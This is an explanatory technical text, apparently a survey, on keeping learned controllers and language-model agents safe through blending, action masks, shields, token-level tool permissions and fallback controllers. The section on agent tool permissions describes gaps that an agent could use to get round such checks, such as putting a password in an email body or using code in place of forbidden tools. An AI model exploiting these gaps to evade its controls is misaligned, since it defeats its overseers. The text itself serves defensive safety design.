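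$$F_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each controller brings any state to zero within two steps. The first turns (*p*, *q*) into (4*q*, 0) and then into (0, 0), and the second turns it into (0, 4*p*) and then (0, 0). Starting from (0, 1), the distance from zero develops as follows:

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
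|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second controller only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Alternating | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| One switch, after step 1 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The equal blend doubles the distance at every step. Other fixed weights also fail unless one controller has more than about 93 per cent of the weight. Repeated switching is worse, multiplying the distance by 16 every two steps. Hard switching therefore doesn't protect a system that can keep switching back and forth.

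When the controller is chosen at random at every step, a system starting from (0, 1) has an even chance of reaching zero on each step, and otherwise its distance from zero quadruples. After ten steps, the system is at zero in all but one of 1,024 runs on average, but in that run the distance is about a million.

A single one-way switch is stable because the second controller has unlimited time to settle the system. But stability only describes where the system ends up. The distance still reaches 16 on the way, four times the maximum either controller produces alone from this start, so a machine that breaks at 10 would fail before settling.

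Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, which requires each controller to stay in charge for a certain period before the next switch. Two steps are enough here, because the state is then zero at every switch. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe a minimum dwell time as one of two standard ways to guarantee stability under switching. The other is to check that a measure of the system's energy falls at each switch.

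Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, prove that for almost any stabilising linear controller and any blending weight strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second stabilising controller that makes the blend unstable. Their theorem applies when the state has at least two dimensions and the controls can move it in every direction independently. The proof needs an exception for controllers that multiply the whole state by a single number at each step, but the theorem as stated excludes only the case where that number is zero.

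Li and colleagues construct the second controller specifically to break the blend, so their theorem doesn't show that ordinary pairs of controllers usually fail. But it does mean that testing each controller alone can't establish that their blend is stable. An engineer can instead calculate the joint spectral radius, the largest long-run growth factor per step that any sequence of switches can produce. A value below 1 guarantees stability under any switching; in the example, the value is 4. Adding every possible weighted average to the set of matrices doesn't change the joint spectral radius, a standard result that *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses. A value below 1 therefore also guarantees stability under any blending, even if the weights keep changing.

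In real systems, careless switching can also lead to a state that the safe controller can't make safe and that the high-performing one never encountered in training. Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues (2020) warn of this in *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits*, where "blending" means a learned rule for switching between the two controllers. Their algorithm learns from rewards and safety costs which controller to use. Its average regret, measured against an expert who never picks a controller that is worse on both reward and safety, approaches zero over time, though the algorithm can still make serious mistakes early on.

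### A weight that only falls

Li and colleagues propose a gradual version of the one-way switch. The trusted policy is a standard linear controller built from a rough model of the system, and the capable policy is a neural network that the engineers can query but not retrain. If *w* is the capable policy's weight, the system works as follows:

1. It starts with *w* = 1, so the capable policy has full control.
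2. At each step, it calculates a confidence score from what has happened so far. The score works like a regression coefficient: it estimates how well the capable policy's departures from the trusted command match the corrections that the rough model turned out to need.
3. It sets *w* to the confidence score or to the previous weight minus a fixed amount, whichever is lower. If the score is not positive, or the previous weight is too small to subtract from, *w* becomes zero.
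4. It repeats this until *w* reaches zero or the system reaches its target.

Because *w* never rises, the two policies can't keep trading control. Li and colleagues prove that the system eventually settles if the real dynamics are close enough to the linear model. Their bound on the distance from the target after *t* steps is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\mu}{\gamma}\right)^{t_0} \gamma^{\,t}$$

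Here *t*₀ is the step at which *w* reaches zero or the system reaches its target. γ, which is below 1, describes how quickly the trusted policy stabilizes the system, and μ increases with the capable policy's error. If μ is 1.2, γ is 0.9 and the handover takes ten steps, the bound grows about sixfold before it starts to shrink. The guarantee therefore covers the final outcome but sets no fixed safety limit before then.

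There is also a performance guarantee, but only if the capable policy is close to optimal. It bounds the competitive ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of the system's cost to the lowest cost achievable with hindsight. One term in the bound comes from the trusted policy's own performance and shrinks if the capable policy keeps more weight at the end. But the capable policy keeps some weight only if the system reaches its target before *w* falls to zero, so in a task that never settles, the trusted policy ends up in sole control.

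Li and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a simulation in which a moving cart balances a pole. The trusted controller's model used twice the true masses of the cart and pole. When the pole started at a large angle, two of the four pre-trained networks, A2C and PPO, became unstable, while the adaptive blend stabilised the pole. Li and colleagues replaced the fixed reduction in *w* with a limit designed to stop the capable policy losing control too quickly, so they didn't test the exact rule in the theorem.

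They also simulated five electric-vehicle chargers with data from a real garage. The capable policy had trained on data from May to August 2019, before the pandemic changed when people arrived to charge their cars. The average total rewards were:

| Test period | Capable policy alone | Adaptive blend |
|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1601.9 | 1489.3 |
| February–May 2020 | 765.7 | 839.7 |
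| May–August 2021 | 1540.3 | 1951.2 |

The blend earned 27 per cent more than the network alone in 2021, when the training data were out of date, but 7 per cent less in late 2019, when they were still accurate. The 7 per cent loss came from constraining a policy that was working well. The comparison leaves out the trusted controller alone, so it is unclear how much of the 2021 gain came from blending and how much from relying less on the network. The charging system also violates one of the theorem's assumptions, so these results are evidence about practical performance only.

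### Mixing as a penalty for leaving the trusted controller

Engineers can also blend the two policies while the capable one is still learning. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, do this to make training more reliable, because the same algorithm can succeed or fail depending on its random starting point. If the learner proposes *a* and the trusted controller proposes *b*, the system carries out

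$$u = \frac{a + \lambda b}{1 + \lambda}$$

where λ sets the trusted controller's influence. This *u* is also the command that minimises

$$(u - a)^2 + \lambda (u - b)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula above. Mixing is therefore equivalent to staying close to the learner's proposal, with a penalty for moving away from the trusted command. If both policies add the same Gaussian noise to their commands, the squared distance is proportional to the KL divergence between the policies, so the penalty is a form of KL penalty.

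The mixed command is then also the centre of the weighted product of the two bell curves. In the steering example, the product is centred on 0 and has the same problem as the average. The product's veto doesn't help, because a bell curve gives some probability to every command, including those that hit the obstacle.

With a fixed λ, the learner can partly cancel the constraint by exaggerating its commands. At λ = 4, the learner has a fifth of the weight, so proposing a change of 0.5 moves the final command by 0.1. The range of commands it can propose limits its influence. If all commands lie between −1 and +1, the final command can differ from the trusted one by at most 0.4.

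Cheng and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, on road data from a chain of five cars, and in a racing simulator. Intermediate values of λ worked best, around 4 for CartPole and 5 for the cars, which gave the learner a fifth and a sixth of the weight, respectively. Smaller values made learning erratic, and larger ones kept the system too close to the trusted controller to improve much. On CartPole, training with the penalty instead of the mixture gave worse and less consistent results, even though the two have the same optimum.

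Their stability result treats the learner as a disturbance that the trusted controller has to withstand. It makes three assumptions:

- The trusted controller is robust and stabilises the system throughout some region.
- The difference between the two policies' commands has a fixed limit.
- The error in the model has a fixed limit.

The system then moves into a smaller zone around the target and stays there. A higher λ shrinks the zone but cannot eliminate the part due to model error. Li and colleagues object to the second assumption because two policies may behave completely differently when the system is far from its target. They add that there is little reason to combine policies that are always similar.

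Cheng and colleagues also let λ vary with the learner's prediction error, so the trusted controller gains weight when the learner's estimate of future reward doesn't match what happens next. This produced the best policy they tested on the racing simulator. But the error measures only how well the learner predicts its reward, so a learner that accurately predicts a faulty reward would receive more control.

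### Weights that depend on the state

A fixed weight gives the trusted policy the same share in familiar and unfamiliar situations. In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) train a second neural network to choose the weight for each state. The trusted policy plans several steps ahead with an estimated model and starts with nearly all the weight in every state. The capable policy gains weight in states where the system has enough experience to estimate that the capable policy's commands will earn more reward. Tian and colleagues prove that the blend's expected reward differs from the trusted policy's by at most an amount proportional to the capable policy's weight and the gap between the two policies' commands.

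Tian and colleagues tested the method in four simulations: two of blood-glucose control, one of a chemical reactor and one of a cart-pole. The method had no failures in the first 100 training episodes of any run, while an unconstrained learner averaged between 19 and 99 failures. The trusted policy alone had no failures either, but the blend later performed better. In the simpler glucose simulation, failures appeared when two properties of the patient were both at or below three-eighths of the values in the trusted policy's model. The researchers attribute all of them to the trusted policy.

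Training adjusts the weight only to increase reward, with no separate safety requirement. If the capable policy becomes optimal for that reward, its weight goes to 1 and the constraint disappears. This is the intended result when the reward is right, but with a reward like the one in the running example, a policy that favors C would get full control.

Cao and colleagues compared this kind of weight with a hard switch and with their own method, AutoSafe, which ties the weight to the safety margin. The table gives the average reward in each task, with the average number of safety violations in brackets:

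| Task | Hard switch | Weight tuned for reward | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 384.5 (0) | 473.7 (39.8) | 477.7 (0) |
| Glucose control | −124.0 (0) | −384.1 (0) | −131.2 (0) |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 (50) | 88.8 (47,150) | 740.8 (0) |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 (0.2) | 477.4 (960.6) | 2,015.2 (0) |

The reward-tuned weight was much less safe here than in the tests by Tian and colleagues, although its safety varied widely between runs. The reported spread for the cart-pole implies that all the violations came from one run out of five. AutoSafe had no violations in any task, but it clearly earned more reward than the hard switch only on the quadrotor. On the cart-pole and the four-legged robot, the difference in reward was smaller than the variation between runs.

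AutoSafe rescales the safety margin so that *m* = 1 means clearly safe and *m* = 0 means the boundary. The trusted policy's weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks. Halfway to the boundary, the weight is 0.38 if *p* is 1 but only 0.08 if *p* is 5. The system learns *p* along with the capable policy, so training can delay the intervention but can't remove it. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, a hard switch gives the trusted policy full control. The safety guarantee comes from this switch and the trusted policy, while the blending makes the transition smooth.

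In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) also rely on full control at the boundary to prove that a blend is safe. They consider the set of states from which a backup controller can keep the system safe. If the backup has all the weight at the edge of this set, the system can't leave it, whatever the other controller does. This also solves the steering problem, because although the average may point the car at a distant obstacle, the backup takes over while the car can still avoid it.

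In an example from van Wijk and colleagues, one controller accelerates towards a boundary at full power and the backup brakes at full power. The blend of the two is safe but oscillates at the boundary. They therefore calculate, at each moment, the smallest backup weight that satisfies the safety conditions, which removes the oscillation. In this example, their method gives the same result as replacing the command with the nearest safe one, but takes much less computation.

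Jäger and colleagues give two further reasons why blends are hard to certify. The two commands can cancel out, and the system can settle in a state that neither controller targets. For example, a robot might stop halfway to its goal because one policy is driving it forward and the other is backing it away. To rule out such problems everywhere, a designer may have to bring in the trusted controller earlier than necessary, which gives up some of the capable policy's performance. Jäger and colleagues chose hard switching instead.

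Another solution is to design a family of controllers in which every blend is stable. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) does this for traffic lights. A learned policy can choose any weights within an approved range, using only past and present information. The queues remain stable however engineers train the policy, as long as traffic stays within the network's capacity. *React to Surprises* (2025) applies the same principle to neural-network controllers, using a class of policies that all stabilise the system. Both approaches guarantee stability, but stability alone doesn't prevent collisions, and neither approach can constrain an existing capable policy from outside the family.

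## Action masking

Blending gives the trusted policy a share in every action. Action masking instead removes forbidden actions before the capable policy chooses, and leaves it free to pick among the rest. If *S* is the permitted set and *p* the capable policy, the masked policy is

$$\pi(a) = \begin{cases} p(a)\,/\,p(S) & \text{if } a \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *p*(*S*) is the total probability that the capable policy gives to permitted actions. In a neural network, the software usually does this by setting the logits of forbidden actions to minus infinity before the softmax. The running example shows what a good mask and three bad ones do:

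| Mask | A (slow, safe) | B (fast, good) | C (harmful) | Average measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.860 |
| Blocks B and C | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Misses C | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.930 |
| Blocks B, misses C | 0.09 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.955 |

With the correct mask, the policy earns as much as the quantilizer with a cap of 10 and never plays C. The last row shows that an overcautious mask isn't always safer, because blocking an action raises the probability of all the remaining actions, including any harmful one that the mask missed.

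The trusted policy's probabilities don't appear in the formula, so the method relies entirely on the permitted set being correct. A correct mask would remove C even if the capable policy gave it a probability of 0.999, whereas the product of the two policies would not. But the capable policy must give at least one permitted action a nonzero probability. If the mask allowed only D, which the capable policy never plays, the formula would divide zero by zero and the system would need a fallback.

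### A permitted set that never runs out

An action can be harmless in itself and still leave only harmful choices later. Suppose an aircraft reaches the mouth of a canyon that is too narrow to turn around in and ends in a wall too high to climb. It can turn back now or fly through three stretches of canyon to the wall. A mask that checks only whether the next position is safe will let the aircraft enter all three stretches, and in the last one the permitted set is empty. Checking three steps ahead would also fail. Checking four would be enough here but not in a longer canyon.

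A designer can avoid choosing a number of steps by working backwards from the dead ends:

1. Start with every state that is safe in itself.
2. Delete any state in which every available action might lead outside the set.
3. Repeat the second step until it deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, permit the actions whose every possible result is also a remaining state.

In the canyon, the first round deletes the third stretch, the second round deletes the second, and the third deletes the first. The mouth remains because the aircraft can turn back there, and the finished mask blocks the aircraft from flying in.

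Krasowski and colleagues point out that the guarantee follows by induction. The system starts in a remaining state. In every remaining state, at least one action is permitted, and every permitted action leads to another remaining state. The system is therefore always in a remaining state, which is safe. This guarantee doesn't depend on the capable policy, but the policy keeps complete control over anything the definition of "safe" leaves out.

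The model behind the mask can be much simpler than the real system, as long as it includes every outcome the real system could produce. Krasowski and colleagues describe a design by Fulton and Platzer that adds a second monitor to detect a wrong model by comparing what happens with what the model allows. In Krasowski and colleagues' own tests on a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor, masked agents never left the safe region, even during training, while unconstrained agents still left it after their training had converged.

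A mask also needs more computation than a check on one proposed action, because it has to verify enough actions to leave the policy a good choice. Continuous commands can't be checked one by one, so Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the full range of commands down to the permitted range. If throttle runs from 0 to 100 and only 30 to 70 is safe, a command of 100 becomes 70, and a command of 60 becomes 54 even though 60 was already safe. Their method also requires the permitted range to be a box with the same centre as the full range, so the permitted range may exclude some safe commands.

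### Shields and risk thresholds

Model checking uses a formal model of a system to work out whether the system can break a rule and how likely it is to do so. The rule is usually written in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never enter lava" or "never open the inner door before the outer one has closed". For rules like the second, the software adds a small memory to the model, in this case to record which doors have closed. The backward procedure then works as before.

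Krasowski and colleagues count a 2018 design by Alshiekh and colleagues among the earliest shields of this kind for learning agents. They say it suits only small, discrete problems, because its construction grows exponentially with the number of states. One exact method for continuous systems becomes impractical beyond four dimensions.

In a random environment, a shield that forbids any chance of breaking a safety rule may forbid every action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses a threshold instead. It defines an action's risk as the probability of eventually breaking the safety rule if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below the threshold. If there are none, it permits the least risky actions, however high their risk is.

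Like a KL limit on each step, a threshold on each action lets risk build up over a run. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that has a 1 per cent chance of a crash, or a longer route that is safe. A threshold of 1 per cent permits the shortcut, because the calculation assumes that the robot will be careful afterwards. If the same choice comes up a hundred times and the robot always takes the shortcut, it has a 63 per cent chance of crashing. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* that choosing freely from their thresholded sets at each step may not preserve the guarantee for the whole period.

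Pranger and Könighofer's main contribution is software that makes shields easier to use. Their library, TempestPy, works with MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. The workflow has three steps:

1. A single command translates the grid world into a formal model.
2. The user supplies a rule and a threshold, and the software calculates the risk of every action in every state. It does this once, before training.
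3. At each step of training or use, a wrapper looks up the current state and gives the learning algorithm a list of true-or-false values, one for each action.

In the first demonstration, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping. Shields with thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent made the agent keep its distance from the lava, and it earned high rewards early in training with only a few falls. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava. The second demonstration added an opponent that could catch the agent. The shield permitted no risk of capture, even if the opponent always made the worst move for the agent. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and avoid capture, while the unshielded one was still getting caught at the end of training.

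These demonstrations are favourable cases because the software generates the model from the environment, so the two match by construction. For any other environment, an engineer has to write the model and a function that translates observations into its states. TempestPy also stores every state explicitly, which restricts it to small problems.

### Shields for uncertain dynamics

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a violation budget to solve the problem of accumulating risk. The designer sets the initial budget, which is the highest acceptable probability of ever breaking the rule. Whenever the agent acts, it assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the probability-weighted average of these budgets can't exceed its current budget. A state in which the agent has broken the rule always needs a budget of 100 per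 cent. If the initial budget is 5 per cent, the average can never rise above that, so at most 5 per cent of runs can end in a violation.

With a budget of 5 per cent, the robot can take the shortcut five times. It can take it a sixth time with a probability of about 10 per cent, and after that it must always use the longer route. Unlike an ordinary mask, this shield can allow an action 10 per cent of the time, because it restricts the probabilities that the agent gives to its actions as well as the actions themselves.

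Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it permits stays within the limit. They also prove that it is close to optimal: for any policy within the limit, the shield permits one that earns almost as much reward. The second result rules out a shield that is safe only because it forbids nearly everything. The possible loss of reward depends on how accurately the software calculates the lowest achievable risk in each state. If that calculation is off by at most 0.001 and the starting state has 0.049 of its budget to spare, the loss is at most 4 per cent of the largest total reward, positive or negative, that a run can produce. If the shield works from a simplified model, the optimality result also requires the model's history to determine the real history.

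Both results also hold when the engineers know only a range for each transition probability. To find the ranges, the software tries every action in every state many times in a simulator and computes a confidence interval for the probability of each possible next state. The shield then assumes the worst values in those intervals.

This takes a lot of data. If an action never causes a crash in 100 trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its crash probability still extends to 3.6 per cent. If the model has 1,000 such probabilities and the engineers want 95 per cent confidence in all of them together, the upper limit rises to about 10 per cent. With 10,000 trials per action, it falls to about 0.1 per cent. Trials alone can't prove that a result is impossible, so the engineers must either know in advance which results can occur or assume that every possible result has at least some minimum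 probability.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man game, with between 10 and 20,000 trials per action. The interval-based shields met the safety limit throughout. With few trials they were so restrictive that they reduced rewards, and in one version of Pac-Man the software couldn't build a shield. With more trials, rewards approached those of a shield built with perfect knowledge. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit when data were scarce. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the proof is better evidence of a low violation rate than the tests are.

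Hashimoto and colleagues extend a shield using data from the agent's own experience. They start from a small region they assume is safe, use one set of data to propose a larger region, and use a fresh set to certify it, because a region that looked safe by luck would pass a test on the data that suggested it. They tried the shield on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With each of two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, the number of training runs without violations rose from 9 of 30 to all 30 when the shield was used. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with DQN but fell from 23 to 20 with SARSA, probably because the shield blocked some of the aggressive moves that build momentum. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to these results because the experiment used a hand-tuned confidence setting.

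### Masks on tokens

A language model has far too many states for a table, because each distinct text so far is a separate state. A formal grammar avoids the need for a table by describing all valid texts with a few rules. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser follows the text as the model writes it, and the system masks any token that would leave no valid way to finish. The same condition keeps the aircraft out of the canyon, and it ensures that the model always has a permitted token. The output is certain to follow the grammar unless a length limit cuts it off.

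The mask distorts the model's choice among valid outputs. Suppose the model writes two-word file commands, and the only forbidden one is "delete archive". It begins with "read" or "delete" with equal probability. After "read", it is equally likely to choose "archive" or "cache", but after "delete", it chooses "archive" 99 per cent of the time.

| Command | Model alone | Token mask | Model's distribution over permitted commands |
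|---|---|---|---|
| read archive | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| read cache | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| delete archive | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| delete cache | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

The mask can't block the word "delete", because "delete cache" is a valid command. Once the model has written "delete", the mask allows only "cache" to follow. The model starts half of its commands with "delete", so half of them become "delete cache", a command it would have given only once in 200 times without the mask.

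Masking divides an output's original probability by the share of probability that the mask permits at each step. In this example, that share was 1 for the first word and 0.01 for the second. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives how this changes the ratio between any two valid outputs. The factors from each step multiply over a long text, so a token mask puts no fixed cap on how much likelier a rare output can become.

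In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with a grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. They asked the Mixtral model for a binary string ending in 1. It wrote one about 90 per cent of the time without the grammar but only 30 per cent with it. The model often began with 0, and the mask then forced it to write 00000.

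The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by *h*, the probability that the model would end with a valid output if it chose that token and continued without a mask:

$$\pi^*(x \mid \text{text}) \propto p(x \mid \text{text})\; h(\text{text}, x)$$

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that this gives the model's own distribution over valid outputs. In the file example, *h* is 1 for "read" and 0.01 for "delete", which reduces the probability of starting with "delete" from 0.5 to about 0.01. The correction depends on how likely the model is to reach a valid ending, while an ordinary mask depends only on whether one exists.

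In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary masking is exact only when *h* is the same for every permitted token, and that calculating *h* for general grammars is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in the class NP. They could calculate *h* exactly for sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings, and found that masking Qwen3-8B moved between 17 and 68 per cent of the probability to the wrong strings. On a grammar of balanced brackets, the figure reached 99.6 per cent. Having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check doesn't correct this, because the checking step reproduces the masked distribution.

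The simplest exact method draws complete outputs without a mask until one is valid. In the file example this takes about two attempts on average, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the number of attempts has no guaranteed limit. Park and colleagues propose ASAp, which starts as an ordinary mask and learns from each output. After writing "delete cache" once, it records that 99 per cent of the probability after "delete" was forbidden, so it rarely starts with "delete" again. It converges on the exact distribution, but slowly when there are many possible texts.

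In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, SHIM, to estimate *h* from information the parser already has. They trained it on 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar and compared the methods on 14 grammars for logical formulas. The table gives the average KL divergence from the exact distribution to each method's distribution, and the average time per output.

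| Method | Divergence in nats | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, simplest version with full parser information | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM changes only the weights of permitted tokens, so its outputs are guaranteed to have a valid form even if its estimates are wrong. The results on database queries were less consistent, and the ordinary mask was best on one of the four queries tested. ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output with the full query grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place, rewarding complete outputs.

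All these corrections restore the capable model's preferences among valid outputs, so it loses less capability and avoids accidents such as the flood of "delete cache" commands. They don't protect against a model that prefers a harmful output the grammar allows.

### Masks as tool permissions

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, such as requests to search a folder or send an email, so a token mask can enforce its permissions. The mask can limit the agent to certain tools and to listed values for their settings. A grammar for database queries can allow only commands that read named columns. If the checker keeps a record of earlier calls, it can also enforce rules about order, such as a ban on outside email after the agent has opened a confidential file.

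A grammar can't restrict free text by its meaning or effects. It can limit an email to approved addresses, but the agent can still put a password in the body. Permission to run arbitrary code leaves a larger gap, because the agent may be able to use code to do everything the forbidden tools do. Some permissions also depend on what the user wanted. If the user says "clear out the old drafts", the agent should be allowed to delete a file only if it is an old draft, and a list of permitted tools can't determine that.

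Permission lists can contain dead ends too. An agent that may lock a database table but not unlock it can follow every rule and still leave the database unusable. Designers should therefore check what the agent can do after each permitted call, as the backward procedure does.

A mask also never makes the agent stop. When it blocks the call the model was about to write, the model writes a permitted call instead, however unlikely that call was. The permitted set should therefore include a request for human help, although the model may give that option almost no probability. Monitoring the permitted share is a more reliable safeguard. In the file example, the share fell to 1 per cent after "delete", and a system could halt when the share is that low.

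Token masks also require control over decoding, which a company that uses a model through an online service may not have. Even if the company has that control, the agent may be able to reach the same tool another way. The alternative is a check at the tool itself, which refuses a forbidden call after the model has written it. Something else must then decide what happens next.

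## Replacing actions and handing over to the trusted policy

The simplest response to a refusal is to let the trusted policy act instead. In the running example, if the checker sends every C to the trusted policy, which then picks an action with its usual probabilities, the probability of C falls to 0.5 × 0.0001, or 0.00005.

The table compares this checker with three worse ones. Action D makes up the small remainder in each row.

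| Checker | A (slow, safe) | B (fast, good) | C (harmful) | Average measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every C | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.00005 | 0.696 |
| Misses one C in ten | 0.455 | 0.490 | 0.050 | 0.719 |
| Catches every C, flags one B in ten | 0.541 | 0.454 | 0.00005 | 0.679 |
| Flags every B, misses every C | 0.455 | 0.040 | 0.500 | 0.764 |

A correct mask earned 0.860, because it passed most of C's probability to B. Replacement earns less because the trusted policy mostly plays A, but it does less harm when the checker is badly wrong. A mask that blocked B and missed C raised C's probability to 0.91. With replacement, it stays at 0.50 because the blocked probability goes to the trusted policy.

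Harm that the checker misses matters much more than the trusted policy's own flaws. If the checker misses one C in ten, C is a thousand times as likely as with a perfect checker. Making the trusted policy safer would barely reduce the chance of C until the checker missed fewer than about one C in 10,000.

The fallback also reduces the reward lost to false alarms. Wrongly flagging a B loses 0.369 on average, the difference between B's reward and the trusted policy's average. If the system took no action instead of falling back, each false alarm would lose the full 0.9.

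### Testing whether the fallback could still cope

In a moving system, the checker has to ask whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, uses the following loop:

1. The capable policy proposes an action.
2. The checker predicts the state that the action would lead to.
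3. From that state, it predicts what would happen if the fallback took over for a fixed number of steps.
4. If the system would stay safe and reach a region where the fallback can keep it indefinitely, the proposal runs. Otherwise the fallback acts.
5. The loop starts again at the next step.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall. The fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the checker runs once a second. The car needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes immediately. If the capable policy holds its speed for one more second, the car needs 60 metres in all. If it speeds up by 2 metres per second over that second, the car needs 69.4 metres. When the car is 65 metres from the wall, the checker allows it to hold its speed but not to speed up. At 58 metres, the checker rejects both actions and the fallback brakes.

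As with a mask, the guarantee follows by induction, and engineers need to verify only the checker and the fallback. The fallback can keep the system safe at the start. A proposal runs only if the fallback could still recover afterwards. Otherwise, the fallback follows a recovery that the checker has already verified. The fallback in Goodall's design is a linear controller, which corrects the system in proportion to its distance from a target state. Engineers have practical methods for calculating the region within which such a controller can keep the system.

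The capable policy can leave that region as long as the fallback could still bring the system back in time. Predicting more steps ahead usually lets it go further but takes more computation. According to Goodall, the number of steps doesn't affect the safety proof.

### The Simplex architecture

This design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha advised letting a complicated component do the work as long as a simple, well-understood one can rescue the system. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) name Simplex as a forerunner of shielding.

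Sha gives the example of a student who has to write a sorting program and is sure of getting bubble sort right, but less sure about a faster method. The program can run the faster method first and then pass the result through bubble sort, which is normally slow but finishes quickly if the list is already in order, and sorts it if it isn't. Another example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

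In the original Simplex design, engineers verify the fallback in advance. The *Black-Box Simplex Architecture* instead checks the fallback's plans as the system runs. Before a new command runs, a checker confirms that the fallback has a safe sequence of commands to follow it. If the fallback can't produce one, the system continues with the last sequence that passed. Only the checker has to be correct, so engineers can also use a neural network as the fallback, and a poor fallback makes the system more cautious but not unsafe.

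### When to hand control back

Goodall's system returns control to the capable policy as soon as a proposal passes the test again. After one second of braking, the car that started 58 metres from the wall is 40.5 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second. Holding that speed for another second and then braking to a stop would take 37.5 metres, so the capable policy regains control. A second later its proposal fails the test, and the fallback brakes until the car stops 3 metres from the wall.

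A more cautious rule returns control only when the system is back in the region where the fallback can keep it. If that region contains only states where the car is stationary, the fallback brakes until the car stops, 18 metres from the wall. Both rules are safe if the predictions are right. Returning control early preserves more of the capable policy's performance but leaves less room for prediction errors.

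Handing back control early can also lead to frequent switching, which can make the system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. The recoverability test prevents the dangerous cases if the safe region has explicit limits. For example, the two controllers that each settle the system within two steps quadruple its distance from zero when they alternate. If a machine breaks at a distance of 10, the test rejects the first controller's opening command, because a handover after it would increase the distance to 16. Switching within the limits can still cause wear or a rough ride, so engineers may also set a minimum time between switches.

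### Small risks over many steps

When the future is uncertain, the checker has to accept some risk at each step, and those risks add up. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare the risk of the proposal with the risk of handing over immediately. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected future cost of safety violations if the system takes action *a* in state *s* and the fallback acts from then on. The fallback takes over when

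$$Q(s, a_{\text{capable}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{fallback}}) > \eta$$

The left side, called the advantage, is the extra risk from letting the capable policy act for one more step. If the estimates of *Q* are exact, the system's total risk satisfies

$$\text{risk of the combined system} \le \text{risk of the fallback alone} + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

The discount factor γ is just below 1 and gives later steps less weight, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count. The bound holds because the difference in risk between the two policies is the discounted sum of the advantages over the steps taken. Each approved proposal contributes at most η, and each step taken by the fallback contributes nothing. With γ = 0.99, setting η to 0.001 adds at most 0.1 to the risk, but setting it to 0.01 can add up to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing if the risk is a probability. Errors in the estimates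 of *Q* loosen the bound further.

A relative test avoids handovers that would not reduce risk. If the fallback already has a 3 per cent chance of failing, a fixed limit of 1 per cent would reject every proposal that relies on the fallback afterwards, even one that is no riskier than handing over. The relative test would allow that proposal. But it limits only the risk that the capable policy adds, so the overall risk still depends on the fallback.

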